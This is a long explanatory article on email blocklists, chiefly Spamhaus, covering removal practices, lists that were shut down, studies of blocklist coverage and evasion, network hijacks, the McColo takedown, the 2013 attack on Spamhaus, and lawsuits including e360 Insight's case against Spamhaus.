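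The email company MailRoute complains that UCEPROTECT has listed thousands of its addresses that never relayed mail. It also reproduces a rejection notice based on UCEPROTECT's Level 1 list, so at least some receivers use that list, though most apparently don't. The hosting company Worldstream tells its customers in *Why we ignore UCEPROTECT listings* (2024) that the effect on their services is negligible, and Scaleway told its own customers much the same in 2021. Receivers' freedom to ignore the list has limited the damage fairly well in this case.

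Spamhaus has no such reason to list too much, because its income comes from receivers. But each free removal request takes staff time and brings in no money, which may help explain why Spamhaus automates removals where it can and promises no deadline for the rest.

Fraudsters have also exploited the demand for paid removal. Word to the Wise describes a company that copied several operators' blocklists, relabelled them and charged senders for removal. The company removed addresses only from its own copies, which left the original listings in place.

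### Lists that nobody maintains

A closed blocklist can do more harm than a badly run one. The Abusive Hosts Blocking List (AHBL) shut down on 1 January 2015, and its servers later began reporting every address on the internet as listed. Receivers that still rejected mail on an AHBL match then rejected all mail. Receivers that used the list for scoring added the same penalty to every message, which could push ordinary mail into the junk folder. Senders had nothing to fix, so each receiver's administrator had to find the cause and delete the list from the configuration.

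Lewis and Sergeant explain why some operators have closed lists this way on purpose. Tens of thousands of sites may use a popular list without checking that it still works, and they keep sending queries after it closes. If every answer is a match, administrators soon notice and stop. This is effective, but people who write to users at those sites have their mail blocked because the administrators neglected to check the list.

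RFC 6471 forbids operators from shutting down a blocklist by listing the whole internet. An operator must first give warning, preferably for a month or more, and can then direct queries to name servers that don't exist. Lookups become slow enough for an administrator to notice, but they return no matches, so mail still gets through. The operator should also keep the domain name indefinitely, since a new owner could otherwise start answering the queries and control which mail the list's remaining users reject. Receivers can protect themselves by switching off any list that returns a match for 127.0.0.1, which no working list contains.

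Proofpoint shut down SORBS in June 2024. The list had held about 512 million addresses in April 2021, roughly three-quarters of them home and office connections. There is no sign that it ended by listing every address. A receiver that kept querying it would have got no matches, so its mail would have kept arriving, along with any spam that only SORBS had been stopping. This is much less disruptive than listing every address, but it is easier to miss, because an administrator who sees slightly more spam than usual has no particular reason to suspect a line added to the configuration years ago.

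### The argument over independent appeal

Spamhaus is actively maintained and doesn't charge for removals, but it judges complaints about its own decisions. In a July 2020 thread on the RIPE anti-abuse list, *botnet controllers*, Alex de Joode objected that Spamhaus acts like a "combined privatised police, court and penal force". He said it sometimes enforced policies that hurt lawful businesses, such as VPNs and cloud services. Because so many organisations use its lists, he thought it had a duty to offer clear policies, a fast and transparent complaints procedure, and some form of arbitration to keep personal preferences out of decisions.

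Jordi Palet Martinez, a network engineer, disagreed. Many years earlier, Spamhaus had a couple of times listed addresses he was responsible for, and it removed them without trouble when he got in touch. He argued that anyone may publish a list of networks that have caused abuse, provided they keep the evidence, and that each receiver decides how to use the list. He said that if Spamhaus was dominant, it was because people trusted it, not because a government had given it a contract.

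De Joode's comparison is slightly off, because receivers carry out the punishment. In principle, each receiver could review a wrongly listed sender's case for itself, and RFC 6471 says that responsibility for filtering decisions stays with the receiving administrator. But the receiver may simply refer the sender back to Spamhaus, as Microsoft did in 2018.

Palet Martinez's own experience doesn't settle the matter either. Unlike a hosting company's customer, he was responsible for the listed addresses, so he was the person Spamhaus wanted to hear from.

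Receivers can stop using a blocklist, which probably does discourage frequent mistakes, as MailChannels argues, but doesn't help the victim of a rare one. If only one in a thousand CSS listings were wrong, between 2,000 and 4,000 addresses would be wrongly listed at any time, and receivers would still be right to keep using the list. A wrongly listed sender with three important customers can phone them and ask their providers for an exemption, but this is impractical for a sender with thousands of customers at hundreds of providers, who can only appeal to Spamhaus.

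Contested SBL cases can go to a "European Review Team" at Spamhaus, according to Shnaider's *How to Remove Your IP from the Spamhaus SBL (2026)*, a guide from a company that sells email-delivery services. Even if that is right, the team is part of the organisation whose decision it reviews. A listed party can also go to court, and one court has ordered a list operator to give reasons for a listing, but few small businesses can afford a lawsuit over a blocked address.

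De Joode's demand for arbitration makes little sense for the CSS, because most entries would expire before an arbitrator could review them. Spammers would also flood any appeal body that had to hear every case. Arbitration is much more reasonable for the SBL, which is small and compiled by people, and which can block whole ranges of addresses for as long as Spamhaus thinks necessary. An outside reviewer could examine the spamtrap evidence in confidence, much as the police used to receive a fuller version of ROKSO than the public did.

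## How well blocklists catch abusers who adapt

Spamhaus says it has extremely few false positives and protects billions of mailboxes, but a receiver can't work out from either claim how much abuse gets past the lists. Researchers have tried to measure this for more than twenty years, and their results vary enormously, mainly because they tested different lists against different kinds of abuser.

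### What to measure

Coverage is the share of abusers that a list contains, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate parties that it contains. Delay is the time between an abuser's first offence and the listing. Overlap is the share of one list's entries that also appear on another.

Suppose that 100,000 addresses send spam and a million others send only legitimate mail. A list containing 60,000 of the spam addresses and 100 of the legitimate ones has 60% coverage and a 0.01% false positive rate. But about 0.17% of its entries (100 of 60,100) are wrong, so a list operator can accurately report two very different error rates for the same list. Counting addresses can also mislead, because one of those 100 might belong to a mailbox provider with millions of users.

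To calculate coverage, a researcher needs a record of who is abusive that doesn't come from a blocklist. No such record exists, so researchers use substitutes. Spamtraps miss any spammer who mails only working addresses. A content filter makes mistakes and may use blocklists, in which case the researcher is partly testing the lists against themselves. Suspicious behaviour, such as probing hundreds of unused addresses, is good evidence, but a careful attacker avoids it.

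Measuring the false positive rate requires a record of legitimate senders, which is even harder to get because a server that behaves well towards one network may be attacking another. Measured delays often understate the real ones, since the first offence may have hit a network that nobody was monitoring. Overlap between lists is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Lists with no entries in common may cover different kinds of abuse, or one may be full of mistakes, while lists with the same entries may have copied them from the same source.

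### How much the lists catch

In 2004, Jaeyeon Jung and Emil Sit of MIT checked spam sources against seven popular blocklists and found 80% of the sources on at least one list, according to *Novel Mechanism to Defend DDoS Attacks Caused by Spam* (Nagamalai, Dhinakaran and Lee, 2010). This measure is generous, because a receiver would have had to reject mail on a match in any of the seven lists to get 80% coverage, and would have taken on the mistakes of all seven. The paper also cites a study of botnets, networks of infected computers under one person's control, which found blocklists remarkably poor at detecting the machines that relayed spam.

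*Blacklists Compared* (2004), a survey by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, shows how easily such figures mislead. Of 25,311 addresses that had connected to mail servers, 18,334 (72%) were on at least one list, and the longest single list matched 47%. But the sample included every address that had connected, not just those sending spam, so some of the matches must have been legitimate senders. The survey left one list, which matched 42%, out of the combined total because it was too aggressive to be widely useful.

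Independent figures for Spamhaus alone are scarce. Spamhaus missed about 36% of spam in 2008 measurements on a single network, which used the SpamAssassin filter to decide what counted as spam. SpamCop did about as well, while SORBS missed 65% and NJABL, which has since closed, missed 98%. SORBS also had a false positive rate of 10%, while the other three had low rates. Catching almost two-thirds of spam with few mistakes is a good result for a check that takes milliseconds, but the measurements are old, and Spamhaus has changed its lists a great deal since. There doesn't seem to be a comparable recent test of the SBL, CSS or XBL.

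Free lists of attackers did worse in a more recent test. Deri and Fusco (2023), in *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness*, compared six of them with the scanners, computers that probe many addresses for weaknesses, seen at an Italian service provider with about 5,000 servers and a northern European university with more than 100,000 addresses. They counted a computer as a scanner if it tried at least 128 unused addresses in a day, because nobody has a good reason to contact an unused address. They ignored web traffic to avoid counting search engines. The rule misses quiet attackers but should rarely catch an innocent computer.

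| List | Scanners at the service provider | Scanners at the university |
|---|---|---|
| Stratosphere | 50.5% | 14.6% |
| Emerging Threats | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| DShield | 11.3% | 4.5% |
| These three combined | 50.9% | 14.7% |

The other three lists caught almost nothing. One of them, Feodo Tracker, covers only certain kinds of malware, so this is weak evidence about its quality. Emerging Threats incorporates Spamhaus' DROP, so DROP can have caught at most 13.6% of the scanners at the service provider. DROP covers only the worst networks, and most scanners are presumably elsewhere.

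Combining the lists hardly helped, even though they had few entries in common, because the other lists' extra entries were mostly not scanning these two networks. Ramanathan, Mirkovic and Yu, in *BLAG*, call this problem overspecialisation, meaning that each list serves a particular purpose. Low overlap is therefore a poor reason to add another list. The gap between the two networks is harder to explain, and Deri and Fusco don't really explain it. It does mean that a list operator's coverage figure may be a very poor guide to coverage on a receiver's own network.

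Deri and Fusco also checked 500 scanners against AbuseIPDB, an online database of abuse reports. It had a record of 98% of those from the service provider, but gave only 25% of them its highest confidence score. Blocking every reported address would stop nearly all of these scanners, along with an unknown number of innocent people, while blocking only addresses with the highest score would miss three-quarters of the scanners. Every list operator has to balance missing abusers against blocking innocent people, and Deri and Fusco concluded that most had chosen to avoid blocking innocent people.

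They found no listed address among the sources of harmless or nearly harmless traffic, which is encouraging. But they didn't check how many listed addresses had never attacked anyone, so the result doesn't give a false positive rate. They also found that about 70% of the scanners that reached one network reached the other within a week. This is a good argument for sharing, since a warning from the first network could protect the second.

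A study of blocked domains illustrates the lack of an independent record even better. Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025), in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, recorded a week of DNS answers on a network serving hundreds of research and educational institutions. They tested the names against three free lists of dangerous domains to see which lookups a DNS service using those lists would have refused. Of 1.79 million different names, the lists matched 27, 2,907 and 236, and no name was on all three.

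These numbers don't show which list was best. The list with 2,907 matches may have protected users from a hundred times as many threats as the list with 27, or it may have blocked thousands of harmless sites. Plonka and colleagues couldn't tell which, because it is hard to find out why a domain is on a list and because curators disagree about what counts as a threat. One list blocked a popular domain that another list's curator had deliberately left off.

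### Late and stale entries

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) measured how long several lists took to detect phishing domains. The list of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, took a median of 42.4 days and an average of 277.3. These times presumably start at registration, so they overstate the delay between a domain's first use for phishing and its detection. If a phisher registers a domain in January and first uses it in June, the measured time includes months when the domain harmed no one. A few such cases would push the average far above the median.

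The differences in timing between lists are more useful. OpenPhish and PhishTank typically listed the same domains about four days after the working group did, and another list, Phishunt, listed them more than two and a half years after. Four days is enough time for a phishing site to collect passwords.

Old entries cause the opposite problem, but how quickly they become outdated depends on the kind of address. When Deri and Fusco reused the Stratosphere list from 13 March for four more days, the share of scanners it matched was only 1.4 percentage points lower than with a fresh copy. Many scanners probably run on rented servers, which tend to keep their addresses.

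Home connections are different. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) studied volunteers who relay web traffic for people in censored countries, often from home. A censor's list of their addresses would still cover about 80% of the volunteers a day after its last update, and 65% after a week. A list of infected laptops would probably go stale in much the same way. *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010) found that over 60% of computers kept a single address for two months, while some of the others changed theirs about once a day. These findings make the three-day expiry of CSS entries look sensible, along with the longer life of SBL entries, which mostly concern servers and networks.

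A stale entry also harms the next owner. In July 2021 Siyuan Miao told the NANOG list that Spamhaus had put one of his company's network numbers on the version of DROP that covers whole networks before the company received the number. The company had written to Spamhaus the year before and received no reply. Another operator guessed that the number had come from a stolen block, so Spamhaus may well have been right about the previous holder.

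### Bystanders on shared addresses

Many people share an IP address with strangers because IPv4 addresses are scarce and internet providers give several customers the same one. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, looked for shared addresses on 151 public lists, including Spamhaus data. They messaged users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent and noted when two or more answered from the same address at once. They also used a network of volunteers' measuring devices to find ranges where addresses pass to different users every day.

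About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and 53% contained at least one that changed users daily. These percentages make the problem look larger than it is, because a list counted if it had even one such address. The team found that several people shared 29,700 of the 2.2 million listed addresses, or about 1.3%.

That is a minimum, since the method detects only people who use BitTorrent. The worst cases affected up to 78 users for up to 44 days. The longer of the study's two collection periods was also 44 days, so some of those listings may have lasted much longer.

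Shared IP addresses are a growing problem for blocklists. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of a large content delivery network, a company that serves websites from computers close to their visitors. It looked for addresses whose traffic rises and falls smoothly each day, because the combined traffic of many households does this, while one household's traffic is erratic. In July 2025 these shared addresses made up fewer than 2% of active addresses but carried over 40% of the traffic, a share that had been rising since early 2024. Listing one of them may cut off hundreds of people, but leaving it unlisted lets an abuser hide among those people.

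Most of the shared traffic comes from ordinary internet providers, but 14% comes from cloud companies, mainly because proxy services run there. Websites on listed addresses share them with fewer others. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that almost half the addresses on several attack lists hosted only one domain and under 10% hosted more than 100.

### How abusers get around a list

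**Spreading the mail.** If a spammer sends a million messages from one IP address, that address will soon be on every list. If the spammer uses 500 addresses, each needs to send only 2,000 messages, and a receiver with 1% of the world's mailboxes would see about 20 from each. This is called snowshoe sending, and it was the original target of the CSS.

A blocklist can respond by listing the whole address range. In mid-2023, Spamhaus had at least four entries for "Suspected Snowshoe" ranges at the real NTT, each covering between 16 and 512 addresses, and one of the entries dated from March 2019. The word "suspected" is accurate, because Spamhaus has to infer that one sender is behind all the addresses. Researchers have also proposed identifying spammers by the pattern of domains they send mail to, which is harder to change than an address.

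A botnet of infected home machines gives a spammer thousands of addresses that cost nothing to replace. The XBL can list a machine only after a sensor has detected it. The PBL is a much better defence, because it covers home connections before any machine on them is infected. Spammers can still send through the provider's own server or a stolen email account, but the provider can then see the mail and stop it.

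**Moving between ranges.** A bulletproof host can rent addresses for as little as a month, use them until they appear on too many blocklists, and then rent others. In *From Scarcity to Opportunity*, Degen, Du and colleagues (2025) collected offers from two address brokers over 82 days and inferred from routing records which ranges were leased. In February 2025, leased ranges were 2.89 times as likely to appear on blocklists as other ranges.

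This is good evidence that abusers like leasing, although it relies on blocklists to measure abuse. The true difference is smaller if list operators are quicker to suspect leased ranges, and larger if abusers return their ranges before anyone lists them. Leasing also hides who is using the addresses, because the public registration still names the owner.

Such hosts can keep operating even when they are well known. Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected* reports that the suppliers of the host Aeza kept it online after governments imposed sanctions on it. *Bulletproof Hosting Watch* (kevlar-agent, 2026), an automated weekly report on 25 such networks, counted 309,276 sessions from them on its decoy computers in the week to 23 November, 21% more than the week before. One network, Pfcloud, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the sessions. A list of 25 network numbers would block all this traffic,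 so these hosts evidently find plenty of networks that don't use one.

**Hijacking ranges.** Networks announce their addresses to each other through BGP, a system that relies largely on trust, so a hijacker can claim a clean, unused range without paying for it. Spamhaus described one range of 65,536 addresses that belonged to a company long ago absorbed into the information group Thomson Reuters. *AS205869, AS57166* (2018), a message to the NANOG list, described an operation that apparently hijacked ranges to lease them to snowshoe spammers.

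DROP helps when hijackers reuse old targets. Richard Clayton, director of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, told a European mailing list that Spamhaus based the part of DROP covering hijacked address ranges on earlier hijackings, after noticing that some ranges were hijacked repeatedly. He warned that a new hijacker may choose different ones.

Hijackers also adapt to technical defences. Many networks now check whether the network that originates a route announcement is entitled to the addresses. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes attackers who in June falsely claimed to be the origin of 13 address ranges. From July they passed the origin check by leaving the true origin in place and inserting themselves further along the route, which at one point affected 1,294 of China Mobile's ranges. A blocklist wouldn't help much either, because listing those ranges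 would harm China Mobile's customers.

### The fake NTT network

The hijack of about 150,000 IP addresses in late 2026 shows how quickly Spamhaus can act and what happens afterwards. According to Spamhaus' *The NTT network that isn't NTT*, published on 4 December, the network involved, AS214432, belonged to a business registered in Britain in 2024. Its website offered "SEO multi-IP hosting" and servers with residential IP addresses, both of which need many addresses. In October the network changed its registered name to "NTT-Communications-Corporation".

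Dormant ranges began to reappear in global routing tables on 9 November. Spamhaus monitors every large block that appears or reappears there. Nearly all are legitimate, but this group stood out. The network announced 31 ranges belonging to others, including the two large Siemens ranges, through a Dutch network called Darkness Reigns. On 12 November Spamhaus' system sent SBL notifications to Darkness Reigns, Siemens and Cogent, the large carrier that connected Darkness Reigns to the rest of the internet.

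The first SBL notices came about three days after the first announcements. Spamhaus hasn't published a time for each range, and it isn't clear when the ranges went onto DROP. Three days is fast compared with the phishing lists, but the network announced some of the ranges for only a few hours. A spammer could have used such a range and abandoned it before Spamhaus listed it.

Listing the addresses also didn't return them to their owners. When Spamhaus published its account, 22 days after the notices, none of the three companies had replied. Siemens' silence is the most surprising, since Spamhaus had written to both its abuse contact and its security team.

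A similar case in 2020 went much better. Spamhaus' *suspicious network resurrections* (2020) reported that 52 dormant North American networks, with about 230,000 addresses, had become active again within days of each other. The carriers Telia, Hurricane Electric and GTT then shut down the networks' announcements. Spamhaus had found the problem in both cases, but the carriers acted only in this one.

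### McColo, 2008

Disconnecting a host can have a much larger effect than listing it, but the effect may not last. McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, housed the servers that controlled several of the largest botnets, including Srizbi and Rustock. Most of the spam connected with McColo came from the infected computers in these botnets, which were spread around the world. In November 2008 the Washington Post journalist Brian Krebs sent evidence to the two carriers that connected McColo to the internet, and both cut it off on 11 November.

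Spam fell immediately when McColo lost its connection, by half to three-quarters according to most estimates. No blocklist has ever had such an effect in one day. But the computers were still infected, and the gangs controlling them only had to get new orders to them. A few days later McColo briefly got a connection through another carrier, and the Rustock gang used it to direct its machines to servers elsewhere.

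Srizbi's designers had prepared for this. When an infected machine lost contact with its server, it calculated a series of domain names and looked for instructions there. The security company FireEye worked out the calculation and registered the names first, but it had to keep buying new ones and soon stopped because of the cost. The gang then registered the next names and regained control. By March 2009 spam was back to about its earlier level, according to Google's mail-filtering service.

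A few emails to two carriers still led to four months with much less spam, which was an excellent result for so little effort. The gangs recovered because McColo's disconnection left their botnets intact and because other hosts would accept them as customers. A second disconnection would probably have achieved less, since botnet owners had learned not to depend on one company.

### The attack on Spamhaus, 2013

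Abusers can also attack the list itself. Nagamalai and colleagues report that thousands of infected computers flooded Spamhaus' servers with traffic in 2003, and that attackers put the servers out of service again in 2006. Similar attacks in 2003 drove two smaller list operators, Osirusoft and Monkeys.com, to close.

The largest attack began on 18 March 2013, after Spamhaus had listed CyberBunker, the Dutch host that A2B Internet had dropped two years earlier. The attackers sent short queries to DNS servers that answered anyone, and forged the source address so the answers went to Spamhaus. According to Cloudflare, which Spamhaus hired the next day to protect its website, a query of 36 bytes could produce an answer of about 3,000 bytes. The attackers could therefore direct about 80 times as much traffic at Spamhaus as they sent themselves.

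The flood of traffic took Spamhaus' website offline. Cloudflare restored it by announcing the same IP address from data centres worldwide, so that each received only part of the traffic. The attackers then targeted the carriers and exchange points that Cloudflare used. The attack reportedly peaked at about 300 gigabits per second, a record at the time. A London teenager later pleaded guilty to taking part.

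The blocklists mostly kept working because receivers don't need the website to use them. Queries went to dozens of DNS servers in different countries, many on other organisations' networks, so an attacker had to overwhelm them all. The largest receivers had their own copies and sent no queries. If a mail server gets no answer, it normally treats the address as unlisted and accepts the message, so a successful attack lets in spam but doesn't stop legitimate mail.

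In a smaller, cleverer attack the same week, a network linked to CyberBunker hijacked the address of one of Spamhaus' DNS servers, as the Dutch hosting company Greenhost discovered. The impostor server reported every address as listed, so receivers that queried it began to reject legitimate mail. Having dozens of servers was a good defence against the flood, but receivers had no way to tell that one of them was false.

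## Lawsuits against blocklist operators

Criminals attack a blocklist's servers, but a blocklisted company with an office and a reputation to protect is more likely to sue. In the American cases, plaintiffs usually claimed defamation, meaning the operator had damaged their reputation with a false statement. They also claimed tortious interference, meaning the operator had wrongfully disrupted their dealings with customers.

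A case can take years to reach trial, and few marketing companies can survive that long if their mail bounces. Several of the first companies to sue therefore asked for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days, before the two sides have presented their full evidence.

### The suits against MAPS

Four companies sued MAPS, which ran the first DNS blocklist, in 2000. Yesmail, a Chicago email marketer with a database of 12 million accounts, was one of the first. MAPS wanted Yesmail to adopt confirmed opt-in (also called double opt-in) and threatened to put it on the RBL. On 18 July a federal judge ordered MAPS not to list Yesmail, according to Computerworld's *Judge blocks Yesmail.com blacklisting* (2000). Yesmail still agreed in August to use only fully verified mailing lists, which ended the suit.

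Harris Interactive, a polling company, sued mail-receiving ISPs as well as MAPS. Internet News' *Microsoft, Harris Interactive Reach Anti-Spam Settlement* (2000) reports that Harris used antitrust law to accuse Microsoft, AOL and ten other ISPs of "unfair and arbitrary" blocking. On 8 August a judge in Rochester, New York, refused to order MAPS to take Harris off the list while the case went on, according to *Pollster loses restraining-order request in spamming case* (2000).

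Harris did better with the receivers. It settled with AOL, and it dropped its suits in September 2000 after Microsoft's Hotmail agreed to accept its mail. MAPS did not take Harris's servers off the RBL until August 2001, according to Internet News' *MAPS, Harris Interactive Put Aside Differences* (2001). Harris could therefore reach millions of Hotmail users for almost a year while still listed. A sender has much less need to beat the list operator if a few large receivers will exempt it, though a small company would probably not have been able to get Microsoft to negotiate.

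MAPS suffered its most serious defeat in November 2000. Exactis, a Denver company that delivered bulk mail for clients, had promised MAPS that spring to make sure its clients' lists were verified. MAPS decided Exactis had broken the promise and put about 150 of Exactis's servers on the RBL. Exactis sued in its local federal court and obtained a restraining order by the end of the week. MAPS had to take the servers off the list and withdraw any suggestion to ISPs that Exactis sent spam.

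Internet News' *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS* reports that a MAPS official admitted during the proceedings that MAPS had received fewer than a dozen complaints about Exactis, which had sent more than four billion emails that year. Most people who get spam never report it, so the low number doesn't prove that the mail was wanted. But the complaints were weak evidence to give a judge in defense of a listing that had effectively shut Exactis down for two days.

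MAPS had better evidence against Media3, a Massachusetts hosting company that it called "spam-friendly". In January 2001 a federal judge refused Media3 an injunction, doubting that the statement was defamatory "because the statement appears to be accurate" (McCullagh, 2001, *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List*). No other MAPS case came as close to a ruling on whether a listing was justified, but the judge's view was only preliminary.

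None of the four cases seems to have reached trial, which was a disappointment for MAPS. Its legal director, Anne Mitchell, had argued in Internet News' *24/7, MAPS Clash over Exactis Lawsuit* that court victories would help establish the law on bulk email and make blocklists legitimate. MAPS settled with Media3 on confidential terms in August 2001 and removed Media3's servers from the RBL. In October it settled with Exactis, which by then belonged to the data company Experian.

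The two sides described the Experian settlement differently. Mitchell said in LinuxSecurity's *MAPS, Experian settle antispam lawsuit* that Experian had promised to require its clients to use only addresses whose owners had given permission. In Chief Marketer's *Experian and MAPS Settle*, Experian stressed that it did not have to adopt double opt-in and that MAPS could not list it again without a court order. Both accounts can be true, since a client can get permission without asking for a second confirmation. But by accepting the court-order term, MAPS gave up the right to decide by itself whether to list one of the largest bulk mailers.

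MAPS had spent several million dollars by 2001, but it is unclear how much of that went to lawyers. Its agreements with Harris, Media3 and Experian all came within about three months of its announcement that it would start charging users. It was short of money and probably could not have paid for three trials. Users left over the new terms, so the lawsuits alone did not end MAPS's dominance. But the lawsuits showed that a company with enough money could get off the list, or at least get its mail delivered, without anyone finding that MAPS had been wrong.

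### e360 Insight sues Spamhaus

MAPS was a Californian company and had to obey American courts, but it was never clear that those courts had any authority over Spamhaus, which was British. The longest case about a blocklist began with this question, which the courts never resolved.

e360 Insight sent advertising email for other businesses from Wheeling, Illinois. David Linhardt founded it in 2003, and it sent more than 6.6 billion messages before it closed in January 2008. Spamhaus listed its addresses on the SBL and put it on ROKSO, the public register of spam operations. Spamhaus (2011) later said that e360 had hidden behind shell companies and sent much of its spam illegally through hijacked PCs. Linhardt denied being a spammer. He and his company sued in an Illinois state court in June 2006 for defamation and for interfering with both their existing contracts and their future business.

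At first Spamhaus defended the case, having it moved to federal court and filing an answer that argued the court had no personal jurisdiction over it, meaning no power to judge a British organisation. Then, at the first hearing, it withdrew its answer and its lawyers. Judge Charles Kocoras warned that this would lead to a default. Its lawyer confirmed that Spamhaus wished to "do absolutely nothing", according to the appeal ruling quoted in Spam Resource's *7th Circuit Court Opinion on e360 v Spamhaus* (2007).

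Spamhaus blames its law firm for a "procedural blunder". In *Spamhaus Appeal* (2007), a post on his blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, John Levine likewise blamed its lawyers, calling their advice dreadful. The appeals court said only that it was unclear why Spamhaus walked out. Whoever was responsible, leaving the case was a serious mistake, because when a defendant does not contest a case, an American court treats the plaintiff's factual claims as true, except for the amount of damages. Kocoras therefore had to accept that e360 was not a spammer, although nobody had shown him any evidence about its mail.

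On 13 September 2006 Kocoras entered a default judgment and awarded e360 $11,715,000, the full amount that Linhardt had claimed in a sworn statement. It had two parts:

- **Lost contracts, $2,465,000.** Linhardt said that three customers had left because of the listing.
- **Lost value of the business, $9,250,000.** Linhardt multiplied the 45 million email addresses in e360's databases by 25 cents, which gave $11,250,000. He then subtracted $2,000,000, which he thought was the company's actual value at the time.

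The 25 cents came from the asking price for another company's database, and there was no evidence that anyone had ever paid it. e360 also leased most of its addresses from others. These problems came out only at a trial in 2010, because nobody was in court to point them out in 2006.

Kocoras also issued an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. It barred Spamhaus from causing any email from e360 or Linhardt to be "blocked, delayed, altered, or interrupted in any way" (Broache, 2007, *Court tosses $11 million judgment against Spamhaus*). Spamhaus also had to post a notice that e360 was not a spammer. It could list e360 again only if the company broke the CAN-SPAM Act, which is much more lenient than Spamhaus' own definition of spam.

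### The request to suspend spamhaus.org

Spamhaus did not pay, and e360 complained that Spamhaus was ignoring the injunction too. Since e360 couldn't easily seize anything in London, it looked for something Spamhaus depended on that an American court might control. It asked Kocoras to suspend Spamhaus' domain name, to either stop others from using Spamhaus' technology or let e360 add them to the lawsuit, and to fine Spamhaus for every day it disobeyed.

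Kocoras thought this went too far and told e360 to narrow the request. It then asked only that either ICANN or Tucows, the company through which Spamhaus had registered `spamhaus.org`, suspend the domain. eWeek's *When in Rome* argued that taking down the website would not affect businesses' ability to use the blocklists, and reported that ICANN said it could do nothing.

eWeek was right about the website, but the request was for the domain name, and receivers look up addresses under names that end in `spamhaus.org`. If Tucows had suspended it, lookups would have begun to fail as soon as DNS servers' stored answers expired. Receivers without their own copies of the lists would then have let spam in until Spamhaus set up a new domain and they changed their configuration. This was probably the most dangerous moment for Spamhaus in any of its lawsuits.

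On 19 October 2006, the judge refused to order the suspension of Spamhaus's domain. Kocoras (2006), in *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project*, reasoned that ICANN and Tucows were not parties to the case and that nothing suggested they were acting with Spamhaus. He also reasoned that suspension would have stopped everything lawful that Spamhaus did there, which was out of proportion to its disobedience over one company. These are good reasons, but they depended on the judge's sense of proportion. His ruling left e360 free to try again.

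### The appeal of 2007

When e360 tried to collect the money, Spamhaus returned to the case. Jenner & Block, a large Chicago law firm, offered to handle an appeal for free. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled on 30 August 2007.

The appeals court upheld the default judgment. According to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007), Spamhaus had given up its objection to jurisdiction by raising it, withdrawing it and accepting a default. The court therefore never decided whether Illinois had jurisdiction over a British list operator. Levine thought Spamhaus had no chance on this point, because if it won, every losing defendant could tell its lawyers to walk out and then start the case again.

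The court threw out the $11.7 million award because a plaintiff has to prove its losses with "reasonable certainty", even when the defendant does not appear in court. Linhardt's statement did not describe e360's relationship with the three customers before the listing, so there was no way to tell whether they would have stayed if e360 had not been listed.

The injunction failed because it went much further than the facts established by the default. The court had to accept that Spamhaus was wrong to call e360 a spammer when it first listed the company, but this did not mean e360 would never send spam in future, and Spamhaus could list it again on new evidence. Spamhaus had never required a violation of the CAN-SPAM Act for a listing, and the appeals court saw no basis for requiring one now. The court added that orders forbidding future speech raise difficult First Amendment questions, but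 did not settle them.

As the Wisconsin Law Journal (2007) pointed out, this meant that the same judge might have had to award e360 damages for a false accusation while finding that the accusation was true. The lower court still had to treat e360 as an innocent company when it set damages. But to get a new injunction, e360 would have to show that one would serve the public interest, and the court could refuse if the evidence showed that e360 was a spammer.

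### From $135 million to $3

After the appeal, e360 only had to produce a reasonable estimate of its losses. It spent the next three years failing to do so.

Linhardt repeatedly missed his own deposition, a session of sworn questioning before trial. In 2008 e360 missed a court deadline for answering Spamhaus' written questions, then named sixteen new witnesses and raised its claim to $135 million. Kocoras barred the new witnesses and any claim above the original $11.7 million. His final opinion and the later appeal ruling give the following figures:

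| Stage | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Default judgment, 2006 | $11,715,000 | Awarded, then thrown out on appeal |
| Exchange of evidence, 2008 | $135,173,577 | The part above $11.7 million barred |
| Start of trial, March 2010 | $122,271,346 | Calculations excluded |
| Closing argument, 2010 | $30,000,000 | Rejected as unreliable |
| Trial judgment, June 2010 | $27,002 | Awarded, then thrown out on appeal |
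| Final appeal, September 2011 | $3 | Final award |

Kocoras (2010), in *e360 Insight, LLC v. The Spamhaus Project*, found it hard to believe any of Linhardt's numbers, because e360 had made less than $332,000 in profit over its existence. Linhardt had multiplied his estimate of revenue per message by the number of messages he thought receivers had blocked. For 2007 he used $6.73 per thousand messages, while the company's accounts suggested about 21 cents.

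Linhardt's count of blocked messages was also unreliable. If a mail provider returned a single error message mentioning Spamhaus, he assumed that the provider had blocked everything from e360 for the whole year, and so claimed that receivers had blocked about 3 billion messages. But his own evidence for 2006 showed that people at 19 of the 100 providers he listed had opened e360's messages and clicked on links. Those 19 providers held more than half of the addresses in e360's active records. Even receivers that used Spamhaus data evidently didn't use it to reject all of e360's mail, which makes the harm from a listing very hard to calculate.

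Judge Kocoras did accept that e360 had lost three customers because of Spamhaus, which together had paid e360 about $27,000 a month. Linhardt wanted four years of these payments, or about $1.3 million, but he admitted that long contracts were unusual in the industry. Kocoras awarded one month of payments, plus a dollar for each of the other two claims.

Both sides appealed. At the hearing in June 2011, Judge Richard Posner called the case "totally irresponsible litigation", according to CircleID's *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus* (2011). In the court's 2 September decision, *e360 Insight, Inc. v. The Spamhaus Project* (2011), Judge Hamilton explained that even the $27,000 award was wrong because it was based on revenue, while the law compensates for lost profit.

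A company that loses a sale also saves whatever it would have spent on that sale. If e360 had to pay $15,000 in fees to earn its $27,000, for example, the listing would have cost it only $12,000. Linhardt argued that all the revenue was profit because e360 had already paid to send the messages. But he had admitted that e360 owed extra royalty fees whenever a message brought in money, and e360 had offered no evidence of how large those fees were. The court could not calculate a loss without that figure, so it reduced the award to one dollar for each claim.

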